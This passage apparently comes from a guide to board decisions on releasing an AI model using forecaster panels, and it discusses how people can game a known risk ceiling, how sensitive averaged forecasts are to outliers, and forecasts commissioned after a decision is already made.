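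People can also game a trigger that they know about. If everyone knows that the ceiling is one point of added risk, a forecaster who favours release has a reason to answer 0.9. The release team may also improve the model only on the tests that the forecasters will see. Warning signs include forecasts that cluster just below the ceiling, and scores that improve on familiar tests but not on new ones. The board can keep the ceiling from the forecasters until they have answered, and use tests that the developer hasn't trained the model on. For one set of Astra's tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

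Decimal places can make a forecast look more certain than it is. Suppose eight of ten forecasters say that an option adds 0.5 points of risk, and the other two say 2.5. The mean is 0.9, just under the ceiling. If one of the two had said 4.0, the mean would be 1.05 and the board would have to reject the option. The board should repeat the calculation leaving out each forecaster in turn, and with higher and lower estimates of the loss. If one person's answer changes the decision, it should favour the option that is easier to reverse.

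Finally, a company may ask for forecasts after it has made its choice, so that it has something to show a regulator. The launch date may already be public, or the forecasts may arrive too late for anyone to act on them. Before paying for a panel, the chair can ask each director to write down which forecasts would change their vote. If no plausible forecast would change the outcome, the board should record that it has already decided and not commission the panel.
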